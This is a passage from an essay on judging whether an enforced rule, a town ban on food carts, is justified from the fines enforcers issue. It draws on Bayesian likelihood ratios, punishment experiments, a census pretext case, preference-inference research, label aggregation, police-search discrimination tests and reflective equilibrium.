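| Clean cart | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| Dirty shop | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.47 | 0.20 |

A fine on a dirty cart is the case the council would most like to publicise, but it doesn't show whether the motive is hygiene, protecting shopkeepers or raising money, since all three would lead to a fine. The council's treatment of a clean cart separates hygiene from the other two motives, because only those two would lead to a fine. Its treatment of a dirty shop separates hygiene from protecting shopkeepers, but not from raising money, since a council short of funds will fine shops too.

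If the council spares a clean cart and fines a dirty shop, the probability of the hygiene motive rises to 0.75. If it does the reverse, that probability falls to 0.09, and protecting the shopkeepers becomes the most likely explanation at 0.69. These results also affect how she should interpret the next fine on a cart. Using the earlier figures for a disinterested council and for one that wants something from the ban, that fine would raise the probability that the ban is justified from 0.5 to 0.71 in the first case and to 0.57 in the second.

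A council that sincerely cares about hygiene may still fail the test. It may have banned all carts because it cannot afford to inspect each one every morning, and its inspectors may fine clean carts because the ban allows no exceptions. If a hygiene-minded council would fine a clean cart with probability 0.9 for this reason, the fine is no longer evidence that the council is insincere. A better test is whether the council would license carts whose owners paid for their own inspections. Similarly, if a separate health department is responsible for the shops, the council's failure to fine them is no evidence of favouritism.

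An insincere council may also pass the test by fining one or two shops for show, so the test is most useful on decisions the council made before anyone questioned its motives. A council that sincerely but wrongly believed migrants' cooking was unclean might pass too, if it applied that belief consistently.

### Enforcers who have to explain themselves

Making enforcers give reasons can change whom they punish. Xiao and Tan (2014), in *Justification and Legitimate Punishment*, used a sender-receiver game like the one in Xiao's earlier study of profitable punishment. A third party saw whether the sender had lied and could then punish the sender. When third parties could profit from punishing, most punished the sender whether or not the sender had lied. When they also had to explain their decisions, significantly more punished only liars. An earlier version, Xiao and Tan (2013), describes this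 group as a majority.

The requirement made punishment better evidence, even for an observer who never read an explanation. Suppose some enforcers punish every sender and the rest punish only liars. If 20 per cent punish only liars, a sender who lied is 1.25 times as likely to be punished as one who told the truth. If 60 per cent do, the liar is 2.5 times as likely to be punished. Enforcers can make money in both cases.

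Senders responded too, and were more likely to see punishment as legitimate and to tell the truth when they knew that the enforcer had to justify the decision. Players could be more confident that good behaviour would protect them from punishment, as they could when Alam and Rai stopped paid punishers from acting against people who had shared.

A duty to explain may work less well on a town council than it did in the game. There, a third party who punished an honest sender had no obvious excuse, because the sender had only told the truth. A council can cite many respectable reasons, such as hygiene, noise, litter and blocked pavements, and can employ someone to write the explanations. The duty will probably restrain the council only if someone compares these explanations with one another and with the facts.

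### Telling people what others think

Enforcers often defend a rule by saying that most people agree with it or already follow it. Bicchieri, Dimant and Xiao (2021), in *Deviant or Wrong?*, tested whether such information makes a weak penalty more effective. They recruited 418 people at the University of Pennsylvania to play ten rounds of a trust game. In each round an investor could send a trustee none, half or all of 8 units of money. The experimenters tripled whatever the investor sent, and the trustee decided how much to give back. The investor could also ask for at least half of the tripled amount, and nearly always did.

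In some groups, a trustee who ignored the request lost 5 units. This penalty was too small to make a selfish person comply, because returning nothing instead of half let a trustee keep 6 more units out of 12, or 12 more out of 24, before the penalty. Some groups also read that most people in an earlier survey had said trustees *should* return at least half, or that most trustees in an earlier experiment *had* returned at least half. The table shows the average share of the money that trustees returned when the investor had made the request.

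| What accompanied the request | Trustee received 12 units | Trustee received 24 units |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.7% | 36.5% |
| Penalty | 34.4% | 36.8% |
| "Most say you should" | 23.7% | 30.5% |
| "Most did" | 23.3% | 30.9% |
| Penalty and "most say you should" | 42.7% | 31.6% |
| Penalty and "most did" | 32.1% | 22.2% |

Neither the penalty nor the information made a statistically significant difference on its own. When returning half was cheap, adding the penalty to the information about what people *should* do raised returns by 14 percentage points over the request alone. When returning half was expensive, that combination had no clear effect. Combining the penalty with the information about what people *did* then led 52 per cent of trustees to return nothing, twice the share with the request alone.

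Bicchieri and colleagues suspected that trustees with 24 units did not believe the information about earlier trustees' behaviour applied to them. It did not specify whether the earlier trustees had received 12 units or 24, so people could tell themselves that only those with less to give up had returned half. In a later survey of 178 students, 53 per cent said that a trustee with 24 units should return at least half, but only 21 per cent thought trustees most often did so. Another 297 people, recruited online, found the information about behaviour less credible for 24 units than for 12. The researchers think the penalty therefore seemed unjustified to some trustees. This is plausible, but the online survey asked different people and did not ask whether the penalty was fair.

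The survey of students also raises a doubt about the combination that worked, because only 35 per cent of them thought that a trustee with 12 units should return half, while 56 per cent thought it enough to return at least the 4 units the investor had sent. The information about what most people said accurately described the earlier group, but it seems to have been most persuasive where it was least accurate. A stated reason can therefore make people comply with a rule without being good evidence for that rule.

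The researchers supplied the information and had nothing to gain from what the trustees did. If the council announced that most residents supported the ban, the announcement would again be cheap talk unless someone else had surveyed them.

### How courts look for pretext

Courts sometimes have to decide whether officials acted for the reason they gave or came up with it afterwards, as the US Supreme Court did in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). The case concerned a census question rather than a sanction, but an onlooker can look for the same kinds of evidence when a council defends a fine. In March 2018 the Secretary of Commerce decided to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census. He said the Department of Justice had requested the data to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act, a law against racial discrimination in voting.

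The government eventually had to add more than 12,000 pages of internal documents to the record. They showed that the Secretary had begun working to restore the question about a week after taking office, with no sign that he was thinking about the Voting Rights Act. His director of policy did not know why he wanted the question, but saw it as his job to "find the best rationale". The director first tried to get a request from the Department of Homeland Security and from an immigration office in the Department of Justice, neither of which enforces the Act. The Justice Department's Civil Rights Division showed interest only after the Secretary had personally contacted the Attorney General. Its letter of request drew heavily on contributions from Commerce staff and advisers. When the Census Bureau offered to discuss other ways to meet the Justice Department's need for data, the department declined.

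The majority concluded that the official reason "seems to have been contrived" and upheld the decision to send the matter back to the Department of Commerce. The order of events mattered because a reason the Secretary adopted late cannot explain why he wanted the question at the start. The refusal to discuss alternatives resembles a failed consistency test, because officials who needed better data would have wanted to hear about other ways to get it. In the town, the onlooker might ask whether the council mentioned hygiene before or after the shopkeepers complained, and how it responded when the cart sellers offered to install sinks.

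The Supreme Court also limited such inquiries. A court may not reject an agency's stated reason merely because the agency also had unstated ones, and it should normally look into officials' thinking only after a strong showing of bad faith. These limits are partly meant to stop judges from intruding on another branch of government, which is not a concern for an onlooker. If she learns that shopkeepers lobbied for the ban, she can lower her estimate of the hygiene motive somewhat without deciding whether the council made it up.

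Earlier in the same opinion, the majority had found the choice to ask about citizenship reasonable and lawful, and it did not say that asking was a bad policy. In Pollock's terms, the evidence of pretext undercut the case for trusting the Secretary's decision but did not rebut it.

Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by two colleagues, dissented from this part of the opinion. He wrote that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason. He feared that political opponents would now tie up government decisions in court by accusing officials of pretext. Such accusations are easy to make, as Thomas said, and they are weak evidence because opponents would often make them whether or not they were true. But the majority relied largely on the government's own records, which are better evidence than an opponent's suspicions.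 Thomas thought that even those records fell far short of proving pretext.

### When power produces agreement

The council might reply that the cart sellers accept its reason. Their agreement would ordinarily be strong evidence, because they lose money under the ban and so have an incentive to find fault with it. But the strength of this evidence depends on how they came to agree.

The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005) that people's acceptance of a justification does not count if the coercive power it is supposed to justify produced that acceptance. He called this the critical theory principle. It develops the idea that might does not make right. If power cannot justify itself, it cannot do so by drilling people until they approve of it. An enslaved person taught from childhood, under threat of the whip, that slavery was natural might sincerely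 say so, but this would do nothing to justify slavery.

The principle also makes sense as a claim about evidence. Suppose the council ran the only school in town and taught every child that food carts spread disease. The sellers who grew up there would probably accept the ban whether or not it was justified, so their acceptance would be almost no evidence either way.

An obvious objection is that all moral education involves some power. Parents stop small children from hitting each other by picking them up, sending them to their rooms or withholding treats, long before the children can follow an argument. The law makes older children attend school. If acceptance never counted when power had helped produce it, hardly anyone's acceptance of any moral rule would count, including the rule against hitting. Williams acknowledged that the hard part is deciding when coercive power has "produced"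 a belief in the relevant sense.

He answered by asking whether people would give up the belief if they properly understood how they had come to hold it. Most people would still believe the multiplication tables after reflecting that they were forced to learn them. Teachers have no obvious motive to teach false ones, and pupils also learn how to check them. But when a privileged group teaches everyone else that its privileges are just, the pupils have only the teachers' authority to go on, and that authority comes from the arrangement in question. They can also see why the teachers would believe and teach this even if it were false.

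Some moral lessons pass this test and others fail. A child who learned not to hit because her parents punished her can later notice that hitting hurts, that she dislikes being hit, and that parents who gained nothing from the rule would teach it too. If they also taught her never to question them, she has more reason to doubt that lesson, since it benefits parents whether or not they deserve such trust. She might still decide that the lesson was sensible when she was three.

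The test is harder to apply to moral beliefs than to arithmetic, because people disagree about what counts as an independent check. Almost any upbringing will pass if the child may judge it only by the beliefs it gave her, but if she must use an outsider's standards, the result will depend mostly on those standards. Williams imagined people starting from their current beliefs and questioning them step by step. This avoids both extremes, but people from different upbringings may still reach different conclusions.

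Aytac (2022), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, objects that the principle covers too much. Aytac reads it as a ban on circular reasoning, in which people trust those in power only because those in power taught them to. But state power can also win people over without coercing them. Some may accept a government's justification because the way the government treats a third group has become part of their identity. Their reasoning is poor, but the government is not dominating *them*. Aytac concludes that the principle does not reliably distinguish legitimate rule from domination, as Williams wanted it to.

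This breadth helps an onlooker who wants to know how strong agreement is as evidence. Suppose some long-established residents approve of the ban because fining migrants makes them feel that the town is still theirs. The council has not coerced them, and they may be sincere about hygiene. But they would approve of the ban however clean the carts were, so the onlooker learns as little from their approval as from agreement that the council had drilled into them at school.

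## When the same sanctions fit both a norm and an interest

Suppose the council has fined every cart that set up in the square this year. Perhaps the ban is justified, the councillors can see this, and they care little about the money. Or perhaps there is nothing wrong with selling from carts and the councillors want the money. If the fines are equally likely under both explanations, no number of them can help an onlooker decide which is true. Statisticians call this an identification problem.

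A fine reflects all the enforcer's reasons combined, so observers can't tell from the fines alone which reason is stronger. A council that cares a great deal about carts and a little about money may issue the same fines as a council with the opposite priorities.

In the earlier calculations, a fine from a council that wanted money was still weak evidence that the ban was justified, but only because the onlooker assumed that such a council would fine less often under an unjustified ban (with probability 0.75) than under a justified one (0.95).

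### Aims and biases

Machine learning researchers met the same problem when they tried to infer people's preferences from their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person using a reward function *R*, which represents her aims, and a planner *p*, which turns aims into actions and includes all her errors and biases. A pair (p, R) fits her behaviour, π, if p(R) = π.

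They prove in one line that behaviour cannot reveal aims. For any aims, there is a planner that ignores them and produces π anyway, so every set of aims fits every pattern of behaviour. Watching her for longer would not help, because they already assume that the observer knows what she would do in every situation.

In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and he can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. He has been betting confidently, but she calls instead of folding. She may want to win the money and think he probably doesn't have the tens. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his confidence that he does have them. These aims are opposites, but both lead her to call. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that someone who could see how Alice reached her decision might be able to tell which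 aim she had. The emails in Ferguson and the internal documents in the census case gave investigators that kind of evidence about officials.

An obvious reply is that we should prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, and argue that three absurd explanations are among the simplest:

- The person has no aims and just behaves this way.
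- At every moment she wants to do exactly what she does, and does it.
- At every moment she wants to do anything else, and always picks the worst option by her own standards.

A program for any of these consists of a description of her behaviour and a few extra lines. A sensible explanation must also specify how strong each of her biases is, which probably makes it longer. Any sensible explanation also has a counterpart of about the same length, in which she wants the opposite of everything and plans so as not to get what she wants.

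The argument has two gaps. Program length depends on the programming language, so someone could contrive a language in which the sensible explanation is shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue only qualitatively that sensible explanations are longer. But the mirror image is a problem in any language that can express "the opposite of" briefly.

People nevertheless judge one another's aims all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that people cannot have learned all of these assumptions from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and compare their result to Hume's complaint about deriving "ought" from "is".

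The argument also applies to the council. Its fines could come from a council that wants clean food but is bad at recognising it, one that wants money and is good at getting it, or one that issues fines out of habit. They could even come from a council that wants the carts to do well but is very bad at helping them. The onlooker rejects this last possibility because of what she already believes about councils. The inverse planning model relies on similar assumptions, namely that enforcers choose fairly sensibly and that none of them prefers to punish acts that are right.

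Later researchers have looked for modest assumptions that make the problem solvable. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, trained neural networks to learn how simulated agents with biases such as short-sightedness turned their aims into actions. They assumed that an agent plans the same way across similar tasks, and either that it was close to optimal or that they already knew its aims in some tasks. Learning the biases could work better than assuming the wrong ones. But the networks planned imprecisely, which reduced accuracy by more than learning the biases improved it.

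An onlooker can test the council on a case where she is already sure of the right answer, such as how it should treat a butcher who sells rotten meat. But Shah and colleagues warn that people may have different biases in different tasks. The council could treat the butcher fairly, since it earns nothing from cases about meat, and still act out of greed in cases about carts.

A roughly correct model of the enforcer may also give a badly wrong answer. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a proof that, in some settings, arbitrarily small errors in a model of someone's behaviour can cause enormous errors in the aims inferred from it. Economists studying human decision-makers have the same difficulty. In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2024) explains that systematic mistakes by a judge or doctor are hard to prove because researchers don't know the decision-maker's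 preferences or all the information behind the decision. He works out which further conditions make such a proof possible.

### Ten fines from one council

The onlooker might hope to make up for weak evidence by collecting more. A trusting learner, who assumes the council is disinterested, multiplies the likelihood ratio by 4 for every fine, so after ten fines the ratio is 4 to the tenth power, or about a million to one in favour of the ban.

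An onlooker who thinks it equally likely that the council wants the money averages over the two kinds of council, as she did for a single fine. But because one motive lies behind all ten fines, she has to average the probabilities of the whole run:

P(ten fines if the ban is justified) = ½ × 0.8¹⁰ + ½ × 0.95¹⁰ = 0.353

P(ten fines if it is not) = ½ × 0.2¹⁰ + ½ × 0.75¹⁰ = 0.028

The ratio is about 12.5, which raises the probability that the ban is justified from 0.5 to 0.93. This is fairly strong evidence, but the trusting learner's ratio is more than 80,000 times as large. The fines also make her 86 per cent sure that the council wants the money, since a council that didn't want it would seldom fine ten carts in a row, even under a justified ban.

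Both calculations assume that the fines are independent once we fix whether the ban is justified and what kind of council it is. That is, the councillors consider each cart afresh, and one fine doesn't change the probability of the next. If they instead decided in January to fine every cart they saw, the ten fines reflect a single decision, and the ratio stays at 1.84, its value after the first fine.

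Repetition helps even less if an interested council ignores whether the ban is justified. In the last column of the table, such a council fines with probability 0.95 in either case.

| Fines in a row | Council known to be disinterested | Even odds; interested council fines less if the ban is unjustified | Even odds; interested council fines regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.84 | 1.52 |
| 2 | 16 | 2.56 | 1.64 |
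| 5 | 1,024 | 4.6 | 1.42 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 12.5 | 1.18 |

In that column the evidence is strongest after two fines and then weakens, because we would expect a long unbroken run of fines from a council that fines everybody. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyses this effect in archaeology, criminal evidence and cryptography. It shows that unanimous evidence can become less convincing as it accumulates if a hidden fault might be affecting every observation.

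### Evidence that separates the explanations

The onlooker would learn more from a change in who profits. Suppose that, after the ten fines, the national government starts taking the revenue from fines, and that an interested council then behaves like a disinterested one. If the council fines three more carts, each fine counts 4 to 1 in favour of the ban, and together they multiply the ratio by 64. Three more fines under the old arrangement would have multiplied it by only about 1.9. If the council lets all three carts go, the evidence as a whole counts about 5 to 1 against the ban, though she would have to check that the council hadn't run out of money for inspectors.

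A decision against the council's interest is also informative when the council still keeps the fines. If the council had fined nine carts and let the tenth go, the ratio would be 3.1 instead of 12.5.

Comparing enforcers also helps, provided they don't share a motive. Suppose ten towns each fine one cart, and each town's council has an even chance of wanting the money, independently of the others. The ratio is then 1.84 to the tenth power, or about 450, compared with 12.5 for ten fines by one council. But if all ten towns need money because the government has cut their grants, their fines are hardly better evidence than ten fines by one council. If a council that makes money from fines and a council that makes money from cart licences both banned carts, that would be stronger evidence, because no single financial interest would explain both bans.

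*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) formalizes a similar idea for machines that learn aims by watching several imperfect performers. The method takes a stated limit on how far each performer falls short of the best possible behaviour, then finds the aims that are compatible with every performer's behaviour within those limits. The limits are assumptions, so an onlooker would need independent grounds for saying how far each council's interests might lead it astray.

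Comparisons work best when the enforcers face the same kinds of cases. Courts in New York City assign bail cases to judges more or less at random, so differences between judges' decisions are unlikely to come from differences between their defendants. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, used this assignment to estimate the average risk of pretrial misconduct among white and Black defendants. They attributed two-thirds of the racial gap in release rates to the judges' decisions rather than to differences in risk.

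### Judging the judges without an answer key

If several enforcers have ruled on the same acts, an onlooker may be able to estimate how reliable each enforcer is without knowing which rulings were right. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, devised a way to do this for medical records, where several observers may record a patient's condition differently and nobody knows the truth. Researchers now use it widely to combine people's labels for training data. *DAiSEE* (2016), for instance, used it to decide how bored or confused people looked in video clips.

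Suppose three councils, A, B and C, have each ruled on several hundred practices, from street music to food carts.

1. Take the majority verdict on each practice as a provisional answer.
2. Use these answers to estimate each council's error rates: how often it condemns acceptable practices, and how often it permits wrong ones.
3. Work out the probability of each answer again, now giving more weight to the more reliable councils. The probability that a practice is wrong is proportional to the share of practices that are wrong, multiplied by the probability that each council would give the verdict it gave if the practice were wrong.
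4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates settle.

Suppose council A is right 90 per cent of the time, councils B and C are each right 60 per cent of the time, and half of all practices are wrong. If A condemns a practice that B and C permit, the score for "wrong" is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.144, and the score for "acceptable" is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.036. The probability that the practice is wrong is therefore 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036), or 0.8, although two of the three councils permit it.

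An onlooker can estimate the councils' reliability from how often they agree. If their errors are independent, A agrees with each of the others on 58 per cent of practices, while B and C agree with each other on only 52 per cent. If errors in both directions are equally common, the onlooker can recover the accuracies of 90, 60 and 60 per cent from these three rates. However, the rates would be the same if A were right 10 per cent of the time and the others 40 per cent. This is the same mirror image as in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. To rule it out, the onlooker has to assume that the councils are mostly better than chance.

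The second step's separate error rates suit interested enforcers, who err mostly in one direction. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compares Dawid and Skene's method with a majority vote in simulations. When the labellers' errors depended on the true answer, the method recovered 88.1 per cent of the answers from three labels each, and the majority vote recovered 79.4 per cent. In another simulation, with no deliberately misleading labellers, the figures were closer, at 88.7 and 85.4 per cent.

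But *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) identifies the method's key assumption: given the true answer, the judges' verdicts are independent. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) calls the method "a popularity contest for labels", because it measures reliability by agreement with other judges. Suppose B and C share a prejudice that leads them to the same verdict every time, and they are still right in 60 per cent of cases. Their perfect agreement makes them look infallible. A agrees with them 58 per cent of the time, and so appears to be right in only 58 per cent of cases. The method has rated the best judge as the worst, and more verdicts would only make that mistake more certain. An onlooker who applied the method to the rulings of slave-owning magistrates would discover which of them best represented the opinions of slave-owners.

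### Do police search some drivers on less evidence?

An onlooker can better judge whether an enforcer was right when there is evidence other than another enforcer's opinion. For example, a police search either turns up contraband, such as drugs or weapons, or it doesn't. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, used the results of such searches to test whether police in North Carolina searched some groups of drivers on weaker suspicion than others.

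The simplest test compares how often police search each group, but police may search one group more because its members give them more grounds for suspicion. The economist Gary Becker proposed comparing the success rates of searches instead. If searches of Black drivers find contraband less often than searches of white drivers, police seem to be searching Black drivers on less evidence.

Becker's test can mislead too. Simoiu and colleagues imagine that white drivers have either a 1 per cent or a 75 per cent chance of carrying contraband, and Black drivers either a 1 per cent or a 50 per cent chance. Officers who search anyone with at least a 10 per cent chance treat everybody alike, but 75 per cent of their searches of white drivers find contraband, compared with only 50 per cent of their searches of Black drivers. The success rate is an average over everyone searched, whereas discrimination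 concerns the drivers whom officers are only just willing to search. This is called the problem of infra-marginality.

The *threshold test* is meant to estimate that borderline directly. It assumes that officers estimate the probability that a stopped driver has contraband, and search if it exceeds a threshold, which may differ by race and police department. The test describes the distribution of these probabilities in each group by an average and a spread. The search rate is the share of the distribution above the threshold, and the success rate is the average probability within that share.

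For each racial group in each department, the test therefore has two observed rates and three unknowns: the average, the spread and the threshold. To make the problem solvable, Simoiu and colleagues assume that race and department contribute separately to the average and the spread, and that these contributions add up on a suitable scale. With 100 departments and four racial groups, this reduces 1,200 unknowns to 606, fewer than the 800 observed rates. They also use prior distributions that pull the estimates for small departments towards the overall average.

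They applied the test to 4.5 million stops by the state's 100 largest local police departments between 2009 and 2014.

| Drivers | Searched | Searches that found contraband | Estimated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

By these estimates, police searched Black and Hispanic drivers on about half as much suspicion as white drivers. In Raleigh, searches of Black drivers succeeded more often than searches of white drivers (16 per cent against 13), so Becker's test would have suggested discrimination against white drivers. The threshold test estimated the search threshold at 6 per cent for Black drivers and 9 per cent for white drivers. The statewide gap persisted when the researchers analysed years, times of day and age groups separately. When they compared days of the week instead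 of races, the test correctly found almost no difference. But the researchers had no record of which offences officers suspected. If officers more often suspected serious crimes when they stopped Black and Hispanic drivers, they might have had a legitimate reason to search on less evidence.

A deeper weakness, which two of the test's inventors and two colleagues later pointed out in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018), is that the results depend partly on the prior distributions and the form of the model, not only on the data. Gaebler and Goel (2024) repeat the criticism in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* and offer a simpler test, which indicates discrimination against a group only if police search its members more often and find contraband on them less often. They prove that a finding of discrimination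 is correct if the ratio between the two groups' distributions rises or falls steadily as the probability of carrying contraband increases. They find that this condition roughly holds in data on lending, law students, bail and policing.

The simpler test, applied to 2.8 million stops by 56 Californian agencies in 2022, indicated discrimination against Black drivers and pedestrians by 33 agencies and against Hispanic ones by 32. It was inconclusive for nearly all the others. The test still relies on an assumption. Simoiu and colleagues had already constructed a case in which police searched one group more often and less successfully even though they favoured it, because officers could more easily tell guilty from innocent people in the other group. Gaebler and Goel's assumption excludes such cases, but search and success rates alone cannot show that it holds.

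None of these tests can show whether the rule behind the searches is justified. They detect a double standard by comparing officers' suspicions with what the searches found, and an officer can apply the same standard to everyone while enforcing a bad drug law. In the town, laboratory tests could similarly show whether inspectors, when issuing fines, hold migrants' carts to a stricter standard of cleanliness than locals' carts.

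### Four punishments, two societies

In the last of their four studies, Radkani and colleagues tested whether repeated punishment brings people's initially different beliefs closer together. One group of 57 people read that "daxing" was harmful and wrong. Another 52 learned nothing about the act, but read that the enforcer cared about justice. Another 56 read that daxing was harmless. Everyone then read that the enforcer had caught a different person daxing on each of four consecutive days and punished each one harshly.

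The researchers treated pairs of these groups as societies. The first society combined people who thought daxing wrong with people who trusted the enforcer. After four punishments, each group had learned from them what the other already believed. The two groups then differed by only 0.05 points on a seven-point scale of how wrong daxing was, and by 0.31 points on how much the enforcer cared about justice.

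The second society combined people who thought daxing was wrong with people who thought it was harmless. After the same four punishments, the two groups still differed by 2.0 points about the act. They also now differed by 1.66 points about the enforcer, although neither group had started with a firm opinion of him. The groups were small and had held their beliefs for only minutes, so people with long-held moral convictions might be even harder to bring into agreement.

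In the small version of the inverse planning model, an act is either minor or serious, and an enforcer is either just or indifferent. Observers who see the same punishments can reach opposite conclusions if they differ in their initial confidence. For example, two observers both start with a probability of 0.5 that the enforcer is just, and both think the act is minor, the first with 90 per cent confidence and the second with 99 per cent. After four harsh punishments, the first gives a probability of 0.73 that the act is serious, and her probability that the enforcer is just has risen to 0.63. The second gives a probability of only 0.19 that the act is serious, and her probability that the enforcer is just has fallen to 0.17.

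A trusting learner would not notice that her starting point mattered, because a ratio of a million to one overwhelms almost any prior. With the more realistic ratio of 12.5 for ten fines, a resident who starts with a 0.5 probability that the ban is justified ends at 0.93, one who starts at 0.1 ends at 0.58, and one who starts at 0.02 ends at 0.20. An onlooker should therefore repeat the calculation from several starting points that reasonable people might hold. If the answers differ widely, she needs evidence about food carts that does not come from the council's decisions, and reasons to think one starting point is better than another.

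## Testing an enforced rule by reflective equilibrium

An onlooker's starting opinion of the ban on food carts depends on her other moral views, such as how free people should be to earn a living in a public place. She can check these views against one another using the method of reflective equilibrium, which involves comparing her judgments about particular cases with general principles and changing one or the other where they conflict. She reaches equilibrium when her judgments, principles and background theories about people and society fit together.

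Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, credit Nelson Goodman with proposing the method and John Rawls with naming it and bringing it into ethics. In *The New Riddle of Induction*, a chapter of a 1955 book, Goodman observes that we justify a deduction by showing that it conforms to the general rules of deduction, and we justify the rules by their agreement with deductions we accept. For example, a rule that lets us infer "A" from "if A then B" and "B" would let someone conclude from a wet street that it had rained, even if a street-cleaning lorry had just gone by. We won't accept that conclusion, so we give up the rule. In other cases we keep the rule and give up the conclusion. Goodman thought this circle harmless because rules and conclusions can correct each other.

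In 1979 Norman Daniels distinguished a narrow and a wide version of the method. In the narrow version, someone looks for principles that match her existing judgments and changes those judgments only slightly. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* compares the result to a grammar, which describes how a person already speaks. In the wide version, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for them, and background theories from fields such as psychology and economics, any of which may lead her to change her mind completely. Daniels required these theories to have some independent support. If a resident defends the ban with a theory that street trade ruins towns, but believes the theory only because she dislikes carts, the theory adds nothing to her case.

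### Whose judgments count

Rawls had described which judgments to start from in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), twenty years before *A Theory of Justice* made the method famous. He wanted *considered judgments*, meaning moral judgments that people make in conditions that favour getting them right. The judges should be reasonably intelligent and well informed, open to argument, aware of their own biases, and able to imagine what other people's interests mean to them. Rawls refused to define competence by race or class, which he regarded as a mark of ideology. He also set conditions on each judgment:

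- The judge will not suffer for deciding one way rather than the other, and does not stand to gain personally.
- The case involves a real conflict of interests, and the judge has looked carefully into the facts and given everyone concerned a fair chance to speak.
- The judge feels certain, and other competent judges decide similar cases the same way.
- The judge has not reached the decision by deliberately applying an ethical principle.

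The council's fines do badly by these standards. Rawls aimed to exclude judgments in which people weigh the merit of their own interests, and a council that wants the money is doing that. Councillors might still pass a literal reading of the condition about personal gain, since they don't pocket the money. An inspector on a fixed salary may fine a cart simply because the ban forbids carts. Rawls excluded judgments that come from applying a principle because we cannot honestly test the principle with them, and the same reasoning applies to the ban.

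A sanction is therefore at most a sign that someone may hold a considered judgment. The inverse planning model can help an onlooker estimate how likely an official is to have sincerely thought a cart seller had done wrong. She would still have to find out why he thought selling there was wrong, and whether he would think so if he had nothing to gain and no ban to apply. It may be easier to ask people directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes philosophers who use surveys or interviews to bring the public's judgments into the method.

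The cart sellers' verdicts on the ban also fail Rawls's conditions, since the sellers lose money under it. But Rawls requires the judge to hear the sellers and to treat their interests as carefully as her own, so she needs their account of what the ban costs them.

### A filter compared with a discount

Rawls's conditions either admit a judgment or exclude it, whereas the probabilistic approach weights each decision by its likelihood ratio. The two approaches treat a fine from a council that wants money in much the same way, because such a fine is weak evidence. They differ greatly when the same council lets a cart go. That decision counted 5 to 1 against the ban, and three such decisions, if made separately, would count 125 to 1. Rawls's conditions exclude all of them, because the council loses money by each decision and so is not immune from its consequences.

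On the other hand, nobody knows the true probabilities behind these ratios, and the filter protects an onlooker from the trusting learner's mistake of becoming almost certain that the ban is justified after ten fines. The filter also applies to judgments rather than people, so a councillor whose view of her own town's ban is worthless might still give a good opinion of a ban in a distant town.

An onlooker can see from the probabilities that the council's decision to let a clean cart go deserves attention, and then ask the inspector why he let it go. If he says that the seller had done nothing to deserve a fine, and would say the same about a cart in another town, she may have found a considered judgment.

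Dellsén's *Probabilifying Reflective Equilibrium* treats people's judgments as degrees of belief. On this account, a person is in equilibrium when she accepts whatever follows from the most probable of the fully comprehensive theories available to her. This avoids having to accept or reject each judgment outright, but a degree of belief measures confidence, which may have little to do with how well placed someone was to judge. A shopkeeper can be certain that carts are a nuisance and only slightly uneasy that most of the people fined are migrants. Rawls advised setting aside judgments made with hesitation. Critics cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reply that this can make distortion worse, and in the shopkeeper's case it would remove the one judgment that might have corrected her.

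### The ban on carts, step by step

Suppose the onlooker has no stake in the ban and wants to test it.

1. She collects her considered judgments about things the council has done. It was right to close a cart whose meat had made people ill. It was wrong to fine a seller whose cart had passed the inspection that shops undergo. It was right to clear the square for the annual remembrance service. And it was right to keep carts away from the old town hall, because they look out of place there.
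2. She proposes a principle: the council may stop people selling food only to protect health or safety.
3. She looks for conflicts. The principle condemns clearing the square for the service, since the carts endangered nobody.
4. She revises one side. She remains sure about the service, so she changes the principle to let the council also interrupt trade briefly when it would disrupt another public use of the square.
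5. She looks again. The new principle still conflicts with her judgment about the town hall. But café tables and delivery vans stand in front of it every day and have never bothered her. She also knows that people tend to like what they are used to. This time she gives up the judgment.

Rawls allowed a principle to overturn a judgment in this way if, on reflection, the judgment seems mistaken rather than the principle. He thought it desirable, though not essential, to explain the error, for instance by a false belief or a narrow bias.

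The total ban fails the onlooker's test, while a rule requiring inspections would pass. The result depends partly on facts, because the same principle might support the ban if carts often made people ill and nobody could inspect them. The fines affected the result only by drawing her attention to certain cases, and more fines would not change it.

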